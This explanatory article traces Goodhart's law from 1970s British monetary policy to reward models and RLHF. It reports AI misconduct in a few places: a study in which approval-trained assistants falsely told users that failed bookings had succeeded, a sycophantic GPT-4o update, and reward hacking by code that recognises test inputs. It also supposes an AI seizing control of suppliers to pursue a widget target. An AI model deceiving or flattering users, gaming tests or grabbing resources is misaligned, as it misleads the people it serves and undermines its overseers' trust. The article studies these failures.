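# Goodhart's law in machine learning: when a training metric improves and unmeasured qualities get worse

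## What does Goodhart's law mean when the thing being optimised is a model?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to steer something. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and most people know it through a later paraphrase, according to which a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. In machine learning, the measure is the score that developers train a model to improve. Their goal may be a chatbot that is useful and truthful, or a program that writes sound code, but they cannot compute those qualities, so they use the score as a proxy. The law concerns what happens to the goal, and to qualities the proxy omits, as the proxy improves.

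In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by a second language model. In some conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Assistants that admitted the error tended to get a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds of training, the ratings had risen and the assistant was telling users about bookings that did not exist. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed the manipulative models to be no worse than before.

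Experiments with simulated users can show that training on approval can produce this, but not how often it does. A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The update's training had drawn partly on thumbs-up data (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

### The training stages and their proxies

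Approval ratings are one proxy among several, because developers train a language model in stages and each stage has a score of its own.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model processes a very large body of text and assigns probabilities to each next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −log p(next token), so it falls as the model gives more probability to what the writer wrote. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes training its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens. The proxy here is resemblance to human text, which doesn't measure whether the text is true or helps anyone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that breaks off after "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model with only pretraining finishes the sentence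 and adds the kind of extraneous text that surrounds such sentences on web pages, while a model with later training answers the question. The loss also doesn't measure how well the model will respond to that later training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two similarly trained versions of the small model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both had learned to follow instructions, the version with 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

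In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and continue training the model with the same loss. The proxy is now how closely the model matches these demonstrations, token by token. The loss does not compare whole answers, and the demonstrations include no examples of what to avoid. An answer with one wrong figure may differ from the demonstration by a single token, which hardly changes the loss.

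Often nobody can write the ideal answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single score r for a prompt and an answer. They assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%.

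This proxy has two layers. The rater's choice stands in for the goal but misses whatever the rater cannot see or does not weigh, such as a failed booking. The fitted model then stands in for the rater's choice and misses more of the goal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on single reactions instead of comparisons. It predicted which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart from the user. When the researchers read the replies that had earned hearts, they found encouraging messages, friendly farewells, and factual answers that users took to be correct. The reward model gave high scores to warmth and farewells but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

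Reinforcement learning then trains the language model against the score. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The policy π is the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs, and the reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second: draw answers from the trained policy and average log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The result is zero if nothing has changed. If training has removed half of what the model used to say, by probability, and kept the rest in proportion, every remaining answer is twice as likely as before and the divergence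 is log 2, about 0.69. The constant β sets the price of moving.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the usual reason for penalising departures from the reference policy: it helps stop the policy from producing poor or unnatural text that the reward model scores highly. But the penalty contains no information about the goal. "Your flight is booked" is fluent English, and after a failed booking the penalty discourages it only to the extent that the reference policy would rarely have written it there.

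Best-of-n raises the same score without changing the model. The developer draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This is also optimisation, and KL divergence can measure it. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1; for the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1). If ties are rare, averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model already gives, and every gap in the reward model carries over to that choice.

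For mathematics and code, a program can replace the reward model by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known one, then returning a pass or a fail. This removes the influence of the rater's tastes and the reward model's errors. But the program does not check everything that matters, such as how code behaves on inputs outside the tests or whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound. A model could pass the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend.

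The order of these stages is no longer fixed. Lambert treats fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning as the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that projects built on checkable rewards often skip preference training. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, using verifiers to score the outcomes, and merged their weights. It then finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning to close gaps that evaluation had exposed in the merged model. Each proxy therefore acts on a model that earlier proxies have shaped, and it can be hard to tell which of them caused a fault in the finished product.

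### Three claims under one name

People invoke Goodhart's law for at least three different findings, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and look only at the top scorers on M, such as the best 1%. In weak Goodhart, M and G no longer correlate within that group, so the proxy has stopped predicting the goal and further optimisation wastes effort but does no harm. In strong Goodhart, the correlation has turned negative, and pushing the proxy higher makes the goal decline, a stage that researchers call over-optimisation.

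The remaining claim is that a quality nobody scored got worse. A chatbot's honesty can fall while users' approval rises, and even while the chatbot becomes more useful overall. Whether it then meets its makers' goal less well depends on how much they value honesty, which can't be read from a training curve. To establish the claim, evaluators have to measure the unscored quality before and after training, and have some reason to think that the optimisation changed it.

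The heart-reaction experiment at Meta shows how easy it is to confuse the three. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot whose reward combined helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the 0.1 weight and 28% with the 0.3 weight. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts under optimisation, and at that level there was not even weak Goodhart. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. Because helpfulness was part of the reward, its fall is better described as a trade-off between two scored qualities after a change of weights than as an effect of Goodhart's law.

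However, nobody had scored how well the model kept a conversation going. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, the heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations the most heavily weighted version said goodbye turn after turn. Meta had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. Hearts given for messages that end the conversation may not predict later activity in the same way, and a higher heart count can't show whether they do.

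### Overfitting, the simplest instance

El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting, a much older problem in machine learning, as an instance of Goodhart's law. The goal is low average loss over everything the data source might produce, and the proxy is the same loss averaged over a finite sample. Suppose a developer fits a curve to ten noisy measurements. A flexible enough curve will pass through all ten, noise included, and may then do badly on an eleventh. During fitting, training loss (the error on the data used for fitting) falls throughout, while test error (the error on fresh data) falls at first and then rises.

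In overfitting, the objective is right but the sample is too small. More data reduces overfitting by bringing the sample average closer to the true one, but it doesn't fix a wrong objective. With more thumbs-up ratings, developers learn more precisely what earns a thumbs-up, which was never quite the goal. Fresh data will also expose overfitting but can leave a wrong objective looking excellent. Meta's extra hearts, for example, came from live users after training had finished. Lambert makes much the same distinction, reserving "over-optimisation" for too much reliance on an external signal and "overfitting" for training data too narrow for the later tests. In RLHF both problems can occur together, because developers fit the reward model itself to a limited set of judgments. More judgments would correct some of its errors, but not mistakes that the raters share.

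Overfitting is also not inevitable. Large neural networks usually do best on new data when they fit their training data perfectly. As training loss declines, test loss can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that their analysis does not explain this.

### Are metrics themselves the problem?

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) trace the problem to how machine learning is defined, not just to badly chosen metrics. They cite textbook definitions in which a program learns if some performance measure improves with experience, and training a deep network means finding parameters that reduce a cost function. In deep learning, the measure is therefore the target by definition. If measures tend to fail when they become targets, AI has this weakness built in, and its efficiency at optimising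 makes the weakness worse.

Thomas and Uminsky support this with real cases from health care and education. A model for predicting strokes treated accidental injuries and colonoscopies as warning signs, because the records showed who had received a diagnosis, and so who used health care a lot. When England set a target for emergency departments, official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Essay-grading software gave high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, setting them beside qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the system will affect.

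The cases are real failures, but they have different causes. The stroke records were a poor proxy for strokes before any optimisation began. In the hospitals, people who understood the target changed how they worked, and sometimes altered their figures, to meet it. The definitional argument would also count every model that works well as a failure, since those models were trained by minimising a cost function too. There must be some difference between the targets that fail and those that don't.

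In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth's central question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Neth is replying to C. Thi Nguyen, who argued that simplified metrics are harmful because they distort our values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong, but points out that a proxy by definition omits part of what we value, so the omission alone cannot explain the harm. Proxies are also useful because people can act on them when the full value is too complicated to measure.

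Neth uses a small model adapted from the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The only good things in it are happiness x and beauty y, true value is x + y, and resources impose the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best available state has x = y ≈ 3.32. Because happiness and beauty compete for the same resources, maximising happiness alone leaves no beauty and x ≈ 4.25, for a total value of about 4.25. The same proxy, which leaves out beauty in both cases, therefore causes a serious loss in a world that began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain in one that began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

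Neth calls the condition that separates them Actual Balance. It holds when the present state contains some of a good that the proxy omits, and every attainable state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start, though the result doesn't show how soon the decline begins. The result also depends on scarcity, because every good in the model uses up some of a shared budget.

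That last assumption is the one to check in a real case. When the booking goes through, the booking assistant can earn the thumbs-up with a true report. A true report no longer earns it when the tool fails and the user cannot see that it has. A developer who knows this could, for example, show the tool's output to whoever gives the rating.

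## Where did the law come from, and what did Goodhart himself claim?

The law began with an equation for how much money people and companies in Britain wanted to hold. In the 1960s, British governments followed the Radcliffe Report of 1959, which gave the money supply little importance, and relied instead on taxes, public spending and ceilings on bank lending. After Britain devalued the pound in 1967 and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, the Fund pressed for more control over money and credit. According to Needham's *The 1981 Budget* (2014), the Bank of England set up a group the following year to test the assumption behind this advice, that demand for money was stable and predictable. Charles Goodhart was the main author of the group's final report.

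### The equations and the reform of 1971

Narrow money, or M1, is cash plus current accounts. Broad money, or M3, adds the other deposits that UK residents hold with UK banks. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), a Bank of England research paper, used an equation of this form:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + a₂ ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r)

Here M* is the amount of money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level, and r is the interest rate on an alternative to money, such as government bonds. People hold less money when the alternatives pay more, so a₃ is negative. Hacche set a₂ to 1, which means that if prices double, people want twice as much money. People adjust their holdings with a delay, closing a fixed share of the gap between what they hold and M* each quarter. For M3, the share estimated from 1963 to 1971 data was about 36%, enough to close 83% of the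 gap within a year.

With a dependable equation of this kind, a government could choose a path for incomes and prices and work out the money growth and interest rates consistent with it. The evidence that such equations were dependable was mixed. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money* (1970), found a fairly close association between money and economic activity, but described the link with interest rates as "neither particularly strong nor stable". In the studies they surveyed, estimates of how much money holdings fell when interest rates rose from 4% to 4.4% ranged from £150 million to £1,500 million. They also warned that the set of assets people accept as payment had changed before and could change again. Two years later Price, in another Bank paper called *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972), judged such equations accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy.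 But some of Price's estimates implied that money holdings would take around five years to make half their adjustment to a change in income.

In September 1971 the government introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. It removed the ceilings on bank lending and ended the main high-street banks' agreement to pay the same rate on deposit accounts, two percentage points below the Bank of England's own rate. From then on, the authorities meant to control broad money by moving interest rates. According to Needham, the work of Goodhart's group provided the basis for the change.

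Hacche then took equations fitted to the years before the reform and tested them on the ten quarters after it. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The test was lenient, because each forecast started from the previous quarter's actual money stock, so errors could not accumulate. The equation for companies' holdings did worst, with an error of over 11% in the third quarter of 1973. The M1 equation remained mostly accurate, with significant errors in two of the ten quarters. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

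Hacche mostly blamed the reform. Banks could now compete for large deposits by offering better rates, and the main banks began issuing certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large sums left with a bank for a fixed time) in their own names. The value of certificates held outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in the five quarters to the end of 1972. The equation had no term for the interest that money itself could earn. M1 excludes such deposits, which would explain why the M1 equation did better. Some of the growth in M3 also came from large companies, which could at times borrow from a bank at one rate and redeposit the money at a higher one without buying anything.

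### A "throwaway line"

Goodhart called this experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a paper he presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, which appeared again as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Data from the 1960s had suggested that the demand for money was stable enough for Britain to base part of its monetary policy on it, but later events exposed a weakness in that basis. He gave the name "Goodhart's law" to the general claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

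Goodhart has never claimed much for the law. In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law*, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. He had noticed that demand-for-money relationships had broken down in many countries by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen as their target. He told the interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he was better known for that line than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles".

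### Was money a target when the relation broke?

Britain did not publish an annual target for the money supply until July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference, but Needham found an earlier, unpublished one in the Treasury's files. In March 1972 the government wanted the economy to grow by 5%. The Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by about 20% for that to happen without a significant rise in interest rates, and officials turned this forecast into a target. They hoped that interest rates would be raised if M3 grew faster than that. The prime minister, Edward Heath, resisted raising them, and M3 grew by 27% that financial year.

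Historians disagree about how seriously to take such figures. In *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, Needham dates unpublished objectives for money from 1971 and rejects the view that governments neglected monetary policy. *The long road to 1981* instead emphasises the reluctance of officials, who doubted that they understood the causal links well enough to set a sensible figure and feared embarrassment if they missed a published one. *Nonmonetary and monetary explanations for inflation* observes that part of the disagreement is over what should count as neglect.

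The timing matters more for Goodhart's law. Hacche's M3 equation was already significantly wrong in the last quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1972, and the 20% target dates only from the end of that period. There was an earlier objective of 3% a quarter in the 1971 Budget speech, but banks had reason to bid for deposits even without a target, and the reform had just allowed them to. The 20% figure was also secret, so no one outside government could have been gaming it.

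Goodhart's observation about chosen targets fits Britain, where M3 was both the measure that policy was meant to control and the one that went wrong. But M3 was also the measure that contained the newly competitive deposits. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so the British figures for these years can't distinguish between them.

### Did the relation collapse at all?

A statistical relationship can appear to fail because the equation leaves something out. To check for this, Hacche refitted the M3 equation on data to the end of 1972, including the interest rate on certificates of deposit from the reform onwards. The forecasts for the next five quarters improved considerably, with only one significant error, though this time the equation predicted too much growth. The estimated effects of income and other interest rates had also shifted, so the new term had not accounted for everything,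 and Hacche advised caution.

Taylor (1987), in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimated an equation for sterling M3 from 1964 to 1985 that also included the interest rate on a later product, high-interest chequing accounts. The equation showed no sign of instability from the 1971 reform and forecast well for the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985. On this evidence, demand for broad money had been stable all along, and the earlier economists had specified it badly.

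This is a good objection to the word "collapse", but a less good defence of using the equations for policy. Nobody in 1971 could have included in the equations the interest rate on accounts that did not yet exist. Even the return on ordinary deposits was hard to study, because the banks' agreement had tied it to the Bank of England's rate. Hacche tried deposit rates in the equations for the earlier period and found no significant effect. A relationship may be real, but a government can't use it to set policy if economists can recover it only after they know which products the banks went on to invent.

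The original example supports a narrower claim than the law's usual wording. The authorities justified new rules with a regularity that had depended on the old ones, and pressure from a target at first played little part in its breakdown.

Better evidence for the effect of pressure comes from later in the decade. From December 1973, a scheme called the "corset" penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a published limit. Some lending moved into channels that M3 did not count, and came back when the government abolished the scheme in 1980. *The long road to 1981* lists this return as one reason sterling M3 grew by about 19% in 1980–81, against a target of 7–11%. Meanwhile, inflation fell from 21.9% in May 1980 to 12.6% the following March. Monetarists expect money to affect prices only after a delay, so a single year proves little, but inflation continued to fall and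 was below 5% in 1983. A deep recession and a strong pound also pushed it down. Still, the money figures were a badly misleading guide to inflation in those years.

### Campbell, Kerr and Lucas

Several people had similar ideas at about the same time. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whose versions go back to 1969, wrote in a well-known 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and that this also distorts the process the indicator is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid a private contractor according to pupils' test scores. The contractor taught the pupils answers to questions on the test. The scores stopped showing what the pupils had learned, and the lessons themselves got worse. Goodhart's remark covers only the damage to the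 indicator, so Campbell's is the closer precursor of the worry about unmeasured qualities.

Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* doesn't depend on a statistical relationship at all. Universities hope that professors will teach well, Kerr pointed out, but reward them for publishing research. A professor who responds by spending less time on teaching has corrupted no indicator, and the count of publications may be perfectly accurate. The mistake was there on the day the university chose the reward. (Economists later worked out the consequences of paying for one task among several.)

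The economist Robert Lucas gave the most exact account of why a regularity might fail. His 1976 critique concerned economic models estimated under one policy and then used to predict the effects of another. Take a simple relation between unemployment u and inflation π:

u = u₀ − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u₀ is the normal rate of unemployment and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. If people expect 2% and inflation turns out to be 4%, unemployment is one percentage point below normal. A record of years in which people always expected 2% would show a dependable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But suppose a government tries to exploit it by holding inflation at 4%. People come to expect 4%, the bracket falls to zero, and unemployment returns to normal. The equation was true throughout. The trade-off in the data held only while expectations stayed where they were.

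Goodhart accepts that his law contains the core of Lucas's argument, but thinks the law is somewhat more general, because the authorities may also change their own behaviour to claim success. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds the law more pessimistic than Lucas's argument. Goodhart's remark offers no remedy, whereas Lucas proposed building people's likely reactions into the model, to estimate relationships that a change of policy would not alter. Taylor's equation is similar in spirit to Lucas's remedy, since it includes the returns that led people to move their money.

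### How a claim about regularities became one about targets

A simpler version was in circulation by 1986, when The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* credited Goodhart with teaching that a statistic which gives true readings when people use it for observation will give false ones when they use it for control. This is a different claim. M3 measured the growth of broad money in 1972 well enough, and the surprise was how much growth there was.

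McIntyre (2000) cites a popular reference book, the *Pears Cyclopaedia* of 1990–91, which still explained the law by saying that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin dropped this banking-specific reason in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability and stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, reworded Hoskin's sentence into the familiar paraphrase, in which a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

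The new wording made the law useful well outside economics, because it can apply to an examination or a hospital waiting time even if nobody has estimated an equation. But it dropped Goodhart's "tend to" and made the adoption of a target the cause of the trouble. Strathern's example was that the more people come to expect a certain examination performance, the less well the examination distinguishes between individuals. That can happen without any decline in what the students know. If good teaching brings nearly everyone up to the top mark, the target has done what the people who set it wanted, but the marks no longer distinguish between students.

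### Systems with no intention to game anything

Most of these accounts involve people who notice a rule and respond to it, and so does Goodhart's own work on machine learning. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a predictive model fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their data at some cost, as loan applicants might if they knew how a lender scored them. Only the people being scored do any gaming. For some kinds of manipulation cost, the remedy is close to Lucas's. The modeller calculates how people would respond to each candidate set of coefficients, then judges the set by how well it predicts after that response.

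A predictive relationship can also break down without anyone intending it. Steele imagines a government that notices that wedding ring sales predict births about a year later, and restricts those sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. They aren't trying to defeat the policy, and may not know it exists. Ring sales had predicted births only because marrying couples customarily bought rings.

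Training a language model against a reward model can fail in the same way. Suppose the confident answers were usually correct among those the raters compared. The reward model may then reward confidence. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more confident, even on questions where it is wrong, so confidence stops being a sign of correctness. This can happen even if the training procedure includes no representation of the raters or their goals. A capable model might also reason about how to raise its score, but the failure doesn't depend on that.

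Reward models have a problem similar to the Bank of England's with deposit rates. Data from before 1971 could not show how depositors would respond to rates that the banks' agreement had ruled out. Similarly, comparisons between a reference policy's answers are a poor guide to how people would judge answers that the policy almost never gave. Hacche could measure the resulting error because the Bank had figures for what M3 actually did. But a developer who has only the reward model's scores will need new human judgments, or some other check on the answers, to find out how wrong the scores are.

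## Why can raising a measured quality lower one that nobody measures?

Kerr's professors neglect their teaching even though the university counts their publications correctly. A more accurate count wouldn't help, because the problem is how the professors spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model of this problem in which pay for one task affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among all their tasks.

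"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses as its main example a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, either side can be right, depending on how the teachers' tasks affect each other.

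### A worker with two tasks

Suppose an employer can measure a worker's effort a on one task but not the effort b on another, and pays w for each unit of a. The worker also cares about the unmeasured task, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume teachers do, and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of b. Let effort cost the worker

(a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b

The worker chooses a and b to make w·a + b, minus this cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task costs the worker exactly what it brings in, so w = a + g·b and 1 = b + g·a. Solving the two equations gives

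a = (w − g)/(1 − g²) and b = (1 − g·w)/(1 − g²)

If the constant g is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both use the same hours. Economists call such tasks substitutes. If g is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the tasks are complements. Suppose a unit of a is worth 1 to the employer and a unit of b is worth 3.

| Interaction | Pay w | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Total value a + 3b |
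|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 9.67 |
| | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 11.33 |

When the tasks are substitutes, doubling the pay triples the measured effort and eliminates the unmeasured effort. An employer who saw only the measured effort would think the scheme a great success. When the tasks are complements, the same raise increases both. Whether unmeasured effort rises or falls therefore depends on whether the tasks compete or help each other, and the employer can't tell which from the measured effort alone.

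A fall in unmeasured effort also doesn't necessarily make the employer worse off. With g = 0.2, raising w from 1 to 2 lowers b from 0.83 to 0.63, but total value rises from 3.33 to 3.75. For every unit the raise adds to a, it takes g units from b, each worth 3, so total value still rises if g is between zero and one third and falls if g is higher.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the best rate of pay, which in this example is 1 − 3g if the measure contains no error. With g = −0.5 the rate is 2.5, well above what a unit of measured effort is worth by itself, because the pay also encourages the other task. With g = 0.5 the rate is −0.5, a fine for measured work, but paying nothing does just as well because effort can't go below zero. The worker then puts 1 unit of effort into b and none into a, for a total value of 3, which is higher than in any of the rows for substitutes.

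Suppose a client can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and a careless job is worthless. If speed and care draw on the same pool of attention, a builder offered any bonus for speed will put all of that attention into speed. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes the builder is willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the client asks.

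### Evidence from teachers and doctors

Performance pay has both raised and lowered performance on unrewarded tasks. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. After two years, pupils whose teachers could earn bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than the control group. They also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. The tasks may well have been complements, since a child who reads better can presumably learn other subjects more easily.

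A British scheme introduced in 2004 tied 20–25% of family doctors' practice income to more than 150 indicators of care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with what earlier trends predicted. Care that earned money was a median of 6.1 percentage points above its trend after one year, but only 0.7 points above after three. Nineteen indicators that never earned money were on trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three. Among these, simple processes, a category that includes recording blood pressure, fell by 4.3 points, while treatments barely changed.

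Competition for doctors' time would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. All nineteen unpaid indicators came from a single study. The paid indicators also declined relative to their trend between the first and third years, so a general slowdown in improvement could explain some of the decline.

### An AI with an incomplete objective

Designers of AI systems have a similar problem to employers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which usually leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission must cause harm. Neth's example of happiness and beauty is a small version of the model in the second paper.

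In the model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world. Every attribute uses up some of a shared resource, so once the resource runs out, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. The AI receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the amounts of these four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. They leave out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

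Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. If the system shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, total value rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, when diversity and well-being reach zero and revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, rises throughout from 2 to 14.1, so it doesn't show when total value starts to fall.

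The first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If the proxy had reached its maximum while some diversity remained, the AI could give up a little diversity and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

This is harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem covers cases where it isn't. If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the AI will eventually push the person's total value below any given level, however low. Among the possible states at or above that level, one has the highest proxy. From that state, the AI can again raise the proxy by sacrificing some of an omitted attribute. Since the AI pushes the proxy to its limit, it will end in a state with a higher proxy than any of these, which must therefore be below the level.

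The proof requires that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ensure this by assuming that the acceptable states form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect. But if each unit of revenue always made up for the diversity lost in gaining it, the AI could keep giving up diversity for revenue without doing harm.

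Neither theorem depends on how the AI optimises, or on its having any intentions. They do depend on its continuing to the end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014): optimisation will often push the variables that an objective leaves out to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that this isn't obvious if the target is an ordinary one, such as making 15 widgets. A factory can do that without changing much else. However, suppose the AI's reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected reward is then

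−(average of v − 15)² − variance of v

Once the average is 15, the AI can still gain by reducing the variance, such as by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. So even a modest target may give an AI a reason to take resources from other things.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change the attributes that the proxy omits. If the proxy matches the person's preferences over the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the person. But this restriction can also prevent all improvement. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only enough attention to keep revenue and engagement at 1 each. It is also hard to tell an AI not to change a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

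The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either issues a new proxy or switches the AI off. If the AI might destroy a lot of diversity for a little more revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which reduces the attributes omitted from the proxy only as much as it must to increase the proxy. The person can then choose a proxy made of the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and small increases in that proxy will make the person better off.

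In the recommendation example, that figure is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy was initially the right one. It stops being right when all four attributes reach 5. Switching the system off at that point keeps the full value of 20. Combining the remedies works more generally. If each new proxy contains only the attributes with the highest and lowest figures, and the AI holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

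But someone has to measure qualities such as diversity and well-being to know when their decline calls for a new proxy. The proof therefore supports measuring more qualities during training, even those that developers don't want to put in the reward. Updating the proxy also requires the AI to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

### What is scarce in a language model?

The first theorem relies on the claim that giving up an attribute the proxy omits frees a resource that can be used to raise the proxy. In a recommendation system, that resource is users' attention. It is less clear what a chatbot frees by becoming less honest.

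Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They assume that an AI system divides a limited amount of effort among many qualities, only some of which developers can score. They prove that the unscored qualities get less effort than they ideally would, and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

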